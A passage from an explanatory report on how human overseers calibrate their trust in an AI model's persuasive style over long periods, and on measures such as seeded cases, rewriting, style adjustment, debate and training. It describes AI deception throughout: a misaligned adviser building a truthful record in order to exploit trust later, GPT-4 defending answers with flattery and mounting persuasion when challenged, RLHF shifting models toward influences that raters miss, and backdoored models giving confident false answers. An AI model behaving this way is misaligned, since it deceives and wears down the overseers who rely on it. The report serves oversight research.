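| Version of the model | Inflation | Analyst subtracts | Sound reports approved | Faulty reports approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 15 | 12 | 79% | 42% |
| Updated, less inflation | 3 | 12 | 34% | 8% |
| Updated, plain wording | 15 | 0 | 98% | 84% |

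If 40 of the month's 400 reports are faulty, the analyst rejects about 76 sound reports from the familiar version and about 236 from the version with less inflation. With the plainly worded version, the analyst approves about 34 faulty reports instead of about 17.

An outdated discount can also favour a worse source. Suppose the office starts using a second model, which inflates by 15 points in a style the analyst has not learned to discount. A supplier described by this model will seem 24 points better than an equally good one described by the updated model, which inflates less.

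Experience can slow the correction. After 16 checks, the analyst's belief has the weight of 20, because the initial belief counts as four. If the analyst applies this belief unchanged to the version that inflates by 3 points, the estimate takes another 20 checks, or ten working days, to fall halfway from 12 to 3. If the analyst instead treated the new version as largely unknown and gave the old estimate the weight of only four checks, the same drop would take two days.

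Selective discounting has a similar weakness. In the earlier example, unsourced figures were a warning sign, and only about 6% of the reports without that sign were faulty. If an updated model names a source for every figure, including the wrong ones, all 400 reports will lack the warning sign and 10% will be faulty. The analyst will still be reassured when the sign is missing, even though its absence no longer helps distinguish sound reports from faulty ones.

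Updates can change how persuasive and how accurate a model is. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), models argued for political positions in conversations with British adults, who rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. A discount learned from the older version would probably have been too small for the newer one. But the researchers had told both versions to persuade, so the difference may be smaller in ordinary work. Participants also did not have months to learn either version's style.

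A change of style can also stop overseers from recognizing an AI's writing, as happened to one of the experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study when the articles came from o1-Pro. However, that study tested whether readers could identify AI authorship. Style changes in AI systems are well documented, but it is still an inference that they cause errors in overseers' discounts.

### When a good record earns too much trust

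A source can also keep its style and exploit the trust that its record has earned. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a source whose motives are uncertain. The source can show that it is reliable only through its actions, so it benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information. This gives even a source with opposed interests a reason to be honest for a while. Such a source would tend to benefit from using up its reputation when a single deception gains more than continued trust is worth. As long as future trust is worth more, the same incentive can sustain an honest relationship without a binding contract.

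How much an overseer can learn from a good record depends on how a misaligned adviser would behave on small matters. Suppose an aligned adviser always tells the truth, and the overseer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is aligned. If a misaligned adviser would tell the truth on small matters 80% of the time, it would give five true answers in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. By Bayes' rule, five true answers raise the overseer's belief that the adviser is aligned to 1/(1 + 0.33), or about 75%.

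| How often a misaligned adviser is truthful on small matters | Belief that the adviser is aligned after 5 truths | After 20 truths |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | More than 99.9% |
| 80% | 75% | 99% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

If a misaligned adviser would always be truthful on small matters, true answers about them teach the overseer nothing about its alignment. The danger is that the overseer assumes a misaligned adviser would be truthful on those matters only 80% of the time. At two full checks a day, an analyst who assumed this would be 99% sure the adviser was aligned after ten working days of true answers, without having learned anything about how it would behave when the stakes are high.

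In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) found that people make this kind of mistake. In each round of their game, a sender and a receiver interacted for 20 periods. In every period, the sender saw whether a hidden number was 0 or 1 and sent a true or false message about it. The receiver then chose a value between 0 and 1, earned more the closer it was to the hidden number, and learned whether the message had been true. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

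One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more when the receiver did worse. Receivers knew the share of computers and that human senders lied about half the time on average, but in the main version they did not know what human senders earned. The 417 participants across all versions were mostly Paris undergraduates.

In the main version, 28% of human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the important fifth period. Standard game theory, which assumes that everyone reasons correctly about everyone else, predicts about 14%. The tactic also earned more than the theory predicts. Senders who used it averaged 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier.

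Under the scoring rule, receivers did best by basing their answer on how likely they thought a lie was, so their choices reveal their beliefs. Receivers who had not yet seen a lie acted on average as if the chance of one was 33% in the first period and about 29% in the fifth. The true risk in the fifth period was about one half, because a receiver who had seen four true messages was slightly more likely to be facing a human who was about to lie than a computer.

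A receiver who assumed that humans lie half the time in every period would have put the risk at only 10%. This assumption is right on average, but how often humans lie depends on the stakes. Among receivers who had seen four true messages, 57% had grown steadily more trusting through the fifth period. Another 24% had grown more trusting at first but became cautious in the fifth, and their expected earnings over the five periods were higher (695 points against 615).

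The tactic nearly disappeared when play stopped after the fifth period, with only 5% of human senders using it, but it survived the other changes to the game. With half as many truthful computers, 25% of human senders still used it. When the fifth period counted ten times as much, 19% did, although standard theory predicted a rise. Perhaps the higher stakes made receivers more careful and senders expected this.

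Receivers in this game had perfect feedback after every message, which few overseers get. This did not protect most of them, because they applied what they had learned on small matters to a case where the sender had a stronger reason to lie. The analyst's forty clean checks would have the same flaw if they all concerned small contracts.

The experiment shows what people do when someone pays them to mislead, but it does not show that an AI model would build a reputation to exploit later. The experiment by Velez and colleagues followed a similar sequence, with weeks of ordinary use before the hidden persuasion, but the researchers chose when the persuasion began. Exploitation by a model that decides for itself when to use up its credibility is still theoretical.

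A good record can mislead even without any strategy behind it. A model may be accurate on small, routine suppliers and unreliable on large ones with complicated accounts, because the large ones are harder to assess. An analyst who trusts the model on large suppliers because it was right about small ones makes the same mistake as the receivers.

### When training follows the raters

If overseers' ratings are used in training, their learned resistance also affects how the model behaves. When raters notice a tactic and mark it down, the reward model learns to score it lower, and the language model then uses it less. Training continues to reward influences that raters have not noticed. This process can occur without the raters or the model intending it.

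Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 50 made persuasive by emphatic wording and 50 by leaving out an inconvenient fact. Raters at first approve 60% of each kind, then learn to distrust emphasis and approve only 20% of the emphatic answers. In each round of training, the model produces the two kinds in proportion to how many of each the raters approved.

| Stage | Emphatic answers | Answers with an omission | Wrong answers approved |
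|---|---|---|---|
| Before raters learn | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| After raters learn | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| After one round of training | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| After two rounds | 10 | 90 | 56 |
| After three rounds | 4 | 96 | 59 |

At the end, the raters still resist emphasis as well as when they first learned to, but this skill hardly helps them any more. On a test containing only emphatic answers, they would still reject 80%. The example assumes that the number of wrong answers stays the same. In practice, training should also reward correct answers, and raters might learn to notice omissions.

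*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how correcting a reward model for one bias redirects training pressure towards others. When developers correct for a preference for long answers, the most likely substitutes are expressed confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. This resembles the loop in the example, except that developers make the correction rather than raters who have learned from experience.

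Sycophancy could plausibly survive a learned discount because raters may see agreement with their own views as accuracy and not as a tactic. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that when raters prefer answers affirming their views, agreement becomes statistically linked to quality, and the model learns to exploit that link. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds that training increases agreement when the reward model scores answers that agree with a user's mistake above answers that correct it. How often this happens in practice has to be measured.

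Higher ratings can accompany more misleading language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and found that evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of its responses after training, a 48% increase. In a test set called Marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements. Paltering is hard to catch because checking each statement reveals nothing false. But the obvious faults increased along with the subtle ones, so the results don't show that subtle faults replaced obvious ones.

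The best-known study on this subject is by Wen and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that RLHF made models better at convincing time-pressed evaluators that wrong answers were right. That result is now in serious doubt because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They call this counter-evidence partial, but think the bugs alone threaten the conclusions.

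Hackenburg and colleagues provide stronger evidence on the effects of training models to persuade. Their three experiments included 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Post-training, which is further training after a model's initial training, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing the instructions raised it by as much as 27%. In one method, the researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, they used it to choose the reply with the largest predicted effect from at least 12 options.

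For two openly available models, this selection increased the shift in opinions by about 2.3 points, from a starting effect of 7.3 points. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, without any instruction to be less accurate. The most persuasive instruction, which told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, reduced accuracy more. With it, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

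The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told a model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further attitude shift of about 0.3 points. An overseer who has learned to distrust emphatic prose might welcome a page of facts and figures instead, and so be more exposed to this kind of influence.

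Persuasion and accuracy do not always move in opposite directions. When the researchers trained the two openly available models to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasiveness did not change significantly. The size of the effects may not carry over to ordinary RLHF, because the reward model in the other method predicted changes of opinion rather than raters' preferences.

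Updating the penalties during training can help. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested this in clinical counselling and creative writing. Without penalties, patterns the reward model favoured spread to most responses. Retraining the reward model on the known patterns did not prevent this, but finding and penalising new patterns during training reduced it. The method can act only on patterns that have already appeared in the model's output, so it would miss an influence that nobody has recognised, as a human rater would.

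Each part of the loop therefore has some support in AI systems. Researchers have yet to demonstrate the whole sequence, in which the same raters learn to resist a style over months and the model trained on their ratings shifts to forms of influence they don't notice.

### When a challenge brings more persuasion

Overseers who distrust an answer often ask the model to justify it, which gives the model another chance to persuade them. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse an invented company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts by 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's output, and classified the persuasive tactics in its replies.

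When consultants challenged GPT-4, it first added statistics and other information that supported its recommendation. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. After more questions, it used a wider mix of tactics, defending its credibility, strengthening its logical case and building rapport. For example, it might present an error as minor, or tell the consultant "You are correct in your assessment" without changing its recommendation.

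The harder the consultants pushed, the more intensely GPT-4 defended its answer. Pushing may not have caused all of the increase, since consultants may have pushed hardest where the model's case was weakest and needed the most defending. Walsh also does not report how often the defence changed a consultant's decision, so its effect on oversight is less certain than the behaviour itself.

Accounts differ on the size of the study. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants, while Walsh's figure of 72 may cover only those who challenged the model. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the study used OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. A business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor's criticism, and if the model's recommendation was reasonable, defending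 it was not a fault.

A model's defence of an answer is evidence that the answer is good only if the model defends good answers more often than bad ones. Suppose the analyst thinks a report has a 50% chance of being faulty and asks the model to reconsider. If the model stands by 90% of sound reports and 60% of faulty ones, a defence lowers the chance of a fault to 40%. If it stands by 90% of both, the chance remains 50%, however many statistics it adds. The analyst also learns nothing from a model that gives way to every objection.

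The extra exchange may still change the analyst's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. The conversations contained more material and took longer, so quantity may explain some of the difference. The practical effect on an overseer is the same either way, because questioning a report inside the chat produces more text from the source under suspicion.

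All of this can happen without any intention to wear the overseer down. Walsh attributes the behaviour to the model being trained to be engaging, but the study analysed conversations without varying the training, so it cannot identify the cause. Later models may also respond differently, as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 differed in how readily they conceded to participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

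### When a stable style protects the overseer

Overseers can learn to correct for a consistent style, as investors apparently did with consistent forecasters. A source that keeps changing its style prevents this correction but may also lose the benefit of familiarity. An overseer who notices the changes can treat each new version as unfamiliar and demand more evidence from it.

Senders also lose influence when they are caught lying. Once receivers in Ettinger and Jehiel's main game had seen a single lie, they almost ignored the sender's messages for the rest of the round, acting as if the chance of another lie was nearly 48%. This was sensible, because the lie proved that the sender was human, and human senders lied about half the time. An overseer who reacted the same way to a model's first serious error would probably be showing blanket distrust, since an honest model can also make mistakes.

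Some receivers learned to recognise the tactic of telling the truth until the fifth period and then lying. Participants played five rounds with different partners. By the last two rounds, 30% of receivers who had already met a sender who used the tactic became cautious in the fifth period, compared with 3% of those who had not. In another version, receivers knew from the start that human senders profited from misleading them. The tactic paid well in the first two rounds of that version, but by the last three it earned no more than other tactics. Experience and knowledge of the sender's motives together seem to have removed its advantage, though the groups were small.

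Overseers may also be able to use signs more stable than style. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked three openly available models to rate how likely each of their own answers was to be correct (belief) and how firmly they could defend it if challenged (commitment). The models often reported more commitment than belief in deceptive answers. In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive answers, human readers said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

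Commitment was easy to change. Instructions about delivery could raise it, and so could training one model on almost 22,000 examples of unethical choices. The examples contained no confidence ratings and no instruction to deceive. The model's reported belief in its deceptive answers did not rise to match its commitment. This is an AI example of training that makes misleading answers more forceful without anyone asking for it, although the training used fixed answers rather than overseers' ratings.

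Low reported belief was a better warning sign than a lack of commitment when models deceived without being told to. Given one deceptive and one non-deceptive answer, it would at best identify the deceptive one 89% of the time. When the instructions asked for false answers, the best figure was 99%.

Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a morning timestamp. Some of these models reported high belief in their false answers, which made the answers harder to detect. An overseer who had learned to treat low reported belief as the sign of a false answer would get no warning from such a model.

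## How long-running oversight can allow for adaptation

Overseers who learn to discount an AI's rhetorical style can discount it too much or too little, gradually stop doing so, or keep applying a discount that no longer fits the AI, all without noticing. Whoever runs the oversight can test the discount regularly, or arrange the work so that less depends on it. Most of the evidence on how well these measures work comes from short experiments and public leaderboards, not from professionals who judge one model for months.

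### Seeded cases with known answers

A seeded case is an output that the organisers already know to be correct or faulty and mix, unmarked, into the ordinary work. In the procurement office, a colleague could slip one sound report and one faulty one into the analyst's twenty each day. After the analyst judges each seeded report, the colleague tells them the answer and withdraws the report so that nobody acts on a planted error. Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command worked similarly.

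The analyst can learn about as much from each seeded report as from a full check, without the hours of work. Adding two seeded reports a day to the analyst's two full checks would halve the time needed to learn the discount. The seeded reports would also show whether the analyst's rejections were right. Regular tests may also slow forgetting, as they did for players of a game about misinformation.

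Seeded cases also let the office estimate each analyst's d′ (how well they tell right from wrong) and c (how suspicious they are in general). The approximate standard error of d′ is:

SE(d′) = √[ H(1 − H) / (n·φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (m·φ(z(F))²) ]

Here n and m are the numbers of sound and faulty seeded reports, H and F are the shares of each that the analyst approves, and φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. The standard error of c is half that of d′. The table applies this to the analyst's first month, when H was 90% and F was 60%, so d′ was 1.0 and c was −0.8.

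| Seeded reports of each kind | 95% range for d′ | 95% range for c |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.3 to 2.3 | −1.4 to −0.1 |
| 25 | 0.2 to 1.9 | −1.2 to −0.4 |
| 50 | 0.4 to 1.6 | −1.1 to −0.5 |
| 100 | 0.6 to 1.4 | −1.0 to −0.6 |

The office can learn almost nothing about d′ from ten of each kind. Fifty of each are enough for a usable estimate, and collecting them takes two and a half months at one of each per day. Comparing two periods requires more. To have an 80% chance of detecting the earlier example of selective discounting, in which d′ rose from 1.0 to 2.1, the office would need about 67 of each kind in each period. It would need only about 27 to detect the shift in c under blanket distrust. The office would therefore notice that an analyst had become more suspicious well before it could tell whether another had become more discerning.

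Errors planted to test an analyst have to resemble the model's real ones. If a colleague changes a figure in a sound report, the analyst may learn to spot the colleague's edits instead of the model's errors. Faulty reports that earlier audits uncovered make better tests, but the office needs enough of them, and an analyst may recognize a report from before.

Seeding also makes errors more common, which can distort the analyst's judgment. Suppose 3.3% of the model's reports are faulty, and missing a fault does nine times as much harm as rejecting a sound report. With one planted fault a day, 8% of the reports the analyst reads are faulty. An analyst who adjusts the threshold for rejecting reports to that 8% rate would catch about four more of the month's twelve real faults but reject about 63 more sound reports, which does more harm overall. Telling the analyst how many reports are planted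 should reduce this problem. Some extra suspicion may still help an analyst who has stopped paying attention.

After a model update, the office needs seeded cases written by the new version. In the earlier example of an update to plainer wording, the share of faulty reports the analyst approved rose from 42% to 84%. If the office added 20 new faulty cases to 100 old ones, the combined rate would be about 49%, which would hide most of the change. Counted separately, the 20 new cases would show about 17 approvals, compared with about 8 at the old rate. The office should also seed sound reports, because an update can instead leave the analyst too harsh.

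### Rewriting outputs in one style

Another approach is to remove the style before the overseer sees it, for example by having a second model rewrite every report in plain prose. If the style inflates every report equally, removing it changes c but not d′, as a perfectly accurate discount would. The overseer, however, no longer has to learn or remember the correction.

Rewriting can also raise d′ if the style helps some reports more than others for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. Suppose the total standard deviation is 10 points and this variation alone has a standard deviation of 6. Removing it leaves a standard deviation of √(10² − 6²) = 8 points, so the 10-point gap between sound and faulty reports gives a d′ of 1.25 instead of 1.0.

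Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, tested how the form of advice affects judgment. They gave 98 people 40 claims to mark true or false, with feedback after every answer and optional advice in one of eight rhetorical patterns. Average accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. Plain evidence and step-by-step explanations helped most. Probing questions produced no detectable improvement, although participants spent 18 seconds longer on them than on plain evidence.

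One pattern presented the evidence in absurd prose, describing noble gases as generous members of high society. Participants still improved by about 18 percentage points, and their final accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy with plain evidence. They could evidently find the useful fact despite the style, so preserving evidence in a rewrite is probably more important than perfecting its tone. However, each pattern was used for only five claims, and each claim appeared in only one pattern, so some differences between patterns may be due to the claims.

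Every pattern made participants more confident, including those that did not make them more accurate. Their favourite pattern, which surrounded the evidence with distracting context, produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy. An office that chose its neutral style by asking overseers what they liked could easily choose one that does not improve their accuracy.

Rewriting can also destroy information. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. If the rewrite turns "I am not sure" and "certainly" into the same flat statement, the overseer loses a real warning. One solution is to remove the emphatic wording and print the model's estimated probability beside each claim in a fixed format. This helps only if the probabilities track accuracy, which seeded cases could test. No rewrite can restore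 an inconvenient fact that the original report left out, and the second model may introduce its own errors.

### Adjusting ratings for style

When many people rate outputs, organisers can correct the ratings for style statistically and leave the outputs unchanged. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, ranks models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which is better. In August 2024 it added a correction for style, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*.

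The leaderboard uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, β, and predicts votes from the difference in strength between two models. Li and colleagues added terms for style:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

The sigmoid function converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The style difference, z, covers length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, and γ is the weight voters give to each. For length, z starts from the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts for much more when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long than when they are 500 and 520.

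Suppose two models are equally good, but A always writes 300 tokens and B always writes 200, so z is 0.2. If γ is 1, A will win about 55% of votes, and a regression without the style term would rate A as stronger. Adding the style term can correct this only if the data also include contests in which length varies independently of the model. If the data contained only A's long answers and B's short ones, the regression could not separate length from quality, just as an analyst who never checks a report cannot separate inflation from quality.

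After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect, and formatting had a minor one.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may correlate with quality. A step-by-step explanation, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. In such cases, correcting for length penalises the model for something voters were right to value. The data come from ordinary use rather than an experiment that varied length alone, so the size of this error is unknown.

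The leaderboard has also had to adapt to changes in the models. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, so the organisers added emoji and positive or negative tone to the correction. Arena warns that a positive tone may go with better answers. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the organisers found in August 2025 that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, so they made uncorrected ratings the default again for that leaderboard. A correction can therefore become outdated or fail to carry over to another task, much as an overseer's discount for style can.

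Other organisations also use this approach. For example, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes a style-control step. The approach is better suited to the ratings developers use in training, where thousands of judgments are available, than to the analyst's verdict on one report. It also corrects only for features that someone has chosen to measure, so training on the corrected ratings could still push a model towards unmeasured ones.

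### Giving the overseer an opposing speaker

An overseer who questions a report usually asks the model that wrote it. When consultants did this with GPT-4, it mostly responded with more persuasion. In a debate, a second speaker argues the other side and tries to expose the first speaker's errors. If both speakers have the same style, that style makes both cases seem stronger by the same amount, so the overseer can compare them without knowing how large the effect is.

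The earlier scoring example shows how this could help. Suppose the style adds 10 points and half the reports are faulty. An analyst who judges reports one at a time and makes no correction is right 62% of the time. Accurately discounting the 10 points raises this to 69%. If the analyst instead sees a right case and a wrong case side by side and picks the more credible one, accuracy is 76%, no matter how many points the style adds to both. The advantage shrinks if the speaker on the wrong side is the better persuader.

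*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) tested debate with 19 people, most of them experienced members of a university debate team, who took turns as judges and debaters. Judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they had not read. Debaters had the full text and could show judges short, verified quotations. In the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The paper also tested both conditions with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers.

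| Speakers | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The table gives the share of questions that judges answered correctly. Human debate's ten-point advantage was statistically significant (p = .04), and these debates were about a third shorter than sessions with a single human adviser. With GPT-4, debate made no significant difference, partly because the model often repeated quotations and argued poorly for wrong answers.

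Judges accepted 74% of a single AI adviser's right claims and 13% of its wrong ones, for a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.2. Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. If human advisers argued each side equally often, judges accepted about 88% of their right claims, for a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about −0.5. Judges were thus better at telling right claims from wrong ones when the adviser was an AI, but they were also more suspicious of it. Michael and colleagues suggest that the AI gave itself away when it lied clumsily, but could never fully remove judges' doubt when it was honest.

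The judges had learned some of GPT-4's habits. They were told the right answer after every session and met regularly to discuss mistakes. They advised one another to be wary of arguments with few or irrelevant quotations, and to ask the model to summarise the whole story, because the summary might reveal the answer it was supposed to argue against. Judges' skill varied more with the single AI adviser than in any other condition, so this knowledge may not have helped everyone equally. These signs came from a 2023 model that was a weak persuader, and a more capable model would probably not show them. The AI sessions also took place later in the project, when many judges had more practice.

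The researchers blamed rhetoric for only 8% of judges' mistakes with human speakers in either condition. In 52% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge failed to extract the key evidence. In 25% of the mistakes in debates, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Requiring a second round would be a simple way to prevent some of those mistakes.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent experiment that used a stronger model to test whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. Across several conditions, 507 people each chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. When participants chose again after a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from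 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and even after the debate its members were wrong more than 40% of the time. Combining the votes of several judges, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but discussion among the judges added nothing. When Carro and colleagues pooled the debate conditions, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. An office could accept confident verdicts and send the rest for a full check.

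Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. An office therefore cannot assume that a cheaper AI judge will benefit from debate as its human overseers might.

Each participant judged only one debate, so the experiment does not show whether people would get used to the debaters' style or tire of the format. The main drawback of opposing cases is the time they take to read. The analyst could not read one for each of the day's twenty reports, but could ask for one when the contract is large or the verdict is uncertain.

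### Training overseers to understand the model

Training might help people resist AI persuasion before they encounter a particular model. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose the response that a reward model would score highest. Some exercises show how models use emotional appeals and personalisation to persuade.

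The study included 274 American adults. About half did the tutorial, while the others watched a video on the history of AI. Each participant then interacted with a GPT-4o agent that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a specific cause, or recommended a hotel. No real money changed hands.

| Scenario | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
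| Money without a cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Hotel recommendation | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All scenarios | 59.4% | 48.2% |

The overall reduction was statistically significant (p = .045), but none of the three separate reductions was. Participants interacted with the agent in the same session as the tutorial, and Fan and colleagues did not test them again. Without a booster, the effect might fade within days, as it did in the misinformation experiments.

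The results look more like general suspicion than selective discounting. If we count donating to the charity as a right answer and paying the agent without a cause as a wrong one, d′, which measures how well participants told the two requests apart, was about 1.2 after the video and 1.1 after the tutorial. Meanwhile c, which measures bias toward refusing, rose from −0.1 to 0.1. This comparison is rough, since refusing to donate is not really an error. Fan and colleagues describe the resistance to legitimate persuasion as a limitation.

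The tutorial may have made people more discerning. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity than the others (about $72 against $62) and less to the agent without a cause ($43 against $61). But only 11 people in each group paid that agent, and these averages leave out everyone who refused to pay. The tutorial also raised participants' ratings of their own AI knowledge, but these ratings did not explain the drop in persuasion.

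Such a course could teach the analyst why a model writes confidently, but not how much this model flatters suppliers. It takes little time and could come before the first real reports, with seeded cases to show whether the analyst has become too suspicious or not suspicious enough.

### Rotating the overseers

Rotating overseers brings fresh attention but loses what they have learned about the model. Studies of inspectors suggest that both fresh attention and experience matter. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before, but less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer. Some of the returning auditors' leniency may have come from personal relationships with factory managers, and that part would not carry over directly to overseers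 of an AI.

Familiarity can also favour an AI model. In 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into contests between two models. Voters tended to prefer a model from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. They may have liked the familiar style, or the new answer may have fitted the conversation better. Arena now corrects for this advantage.

How much rotation hurts oversight depends on what an overseer has to learn. In the earlier example with a true inflation of 15 points, the average discount would be only about 7.5 points if a new analyst took over every week. It would be about 11.4 with monthly rotation and about 13.3 with quarterly rotation, so staying longer soon adds little. But learning how much a particular warning sign matters took nearly three months, so monthly rotation would never leave enough time for it.

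The departing analyst can reduce this loss by passing on the estimated discount, the warning signs and the errors they are based on. The new analyst should treat these as a starting point, because the discount may be outdated if the model has been updated.

Shorter breaks may restore overseers' attention without sacrificing their experience. In Anthropic's test, refusals of the dangerous command fell within a single session, so moving overseers to other tasks during the day might help more than replacing them every few months. Another compromise is to overlap postings, so that a newcomer and an experienced analyst separately judge some of the same reports. If their verdicts start to diverge, a full check can show who is wrong.

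### Which measure addresses which failure

The table compares the measures by the failures they address. Some entries are inferences from how a measure works, because few of the experiments lasted long enough to test forgetting or a change of style.

| Measure | No recognition | Wrong correction | Forgetting | Changed style | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases | Helps if feedback explains the error | Helps directly | Helps through practice | Helps if repeated with the new version | Preparing realistic cases |
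| Neutral rewriting | Makes recognition less necessary | Leaves less to correct | Leaves less to remember | Helps with wording, not omissions | Loss of useful signs of doubt |
| Statistical adjustment | Works without it for measured features | Helps for measured features | Does not rely on memory | Needs updating | Many ratings, and some penalty for real quality |
| Opposing speaker | An opponent can point out the tactic | Cancels a shared style | Relies little on memory | Helps if both speakers change alike | More reading |
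| Training | Helps with general tactics | May cause too much suspicion | Probably needs repeating | Helps little with a specific change | Staff time |
| Rotation | New overseers start without it | Discards good and bad discounts alike | Restores attention but loses knowledge | Removes old habits | Lost experience |
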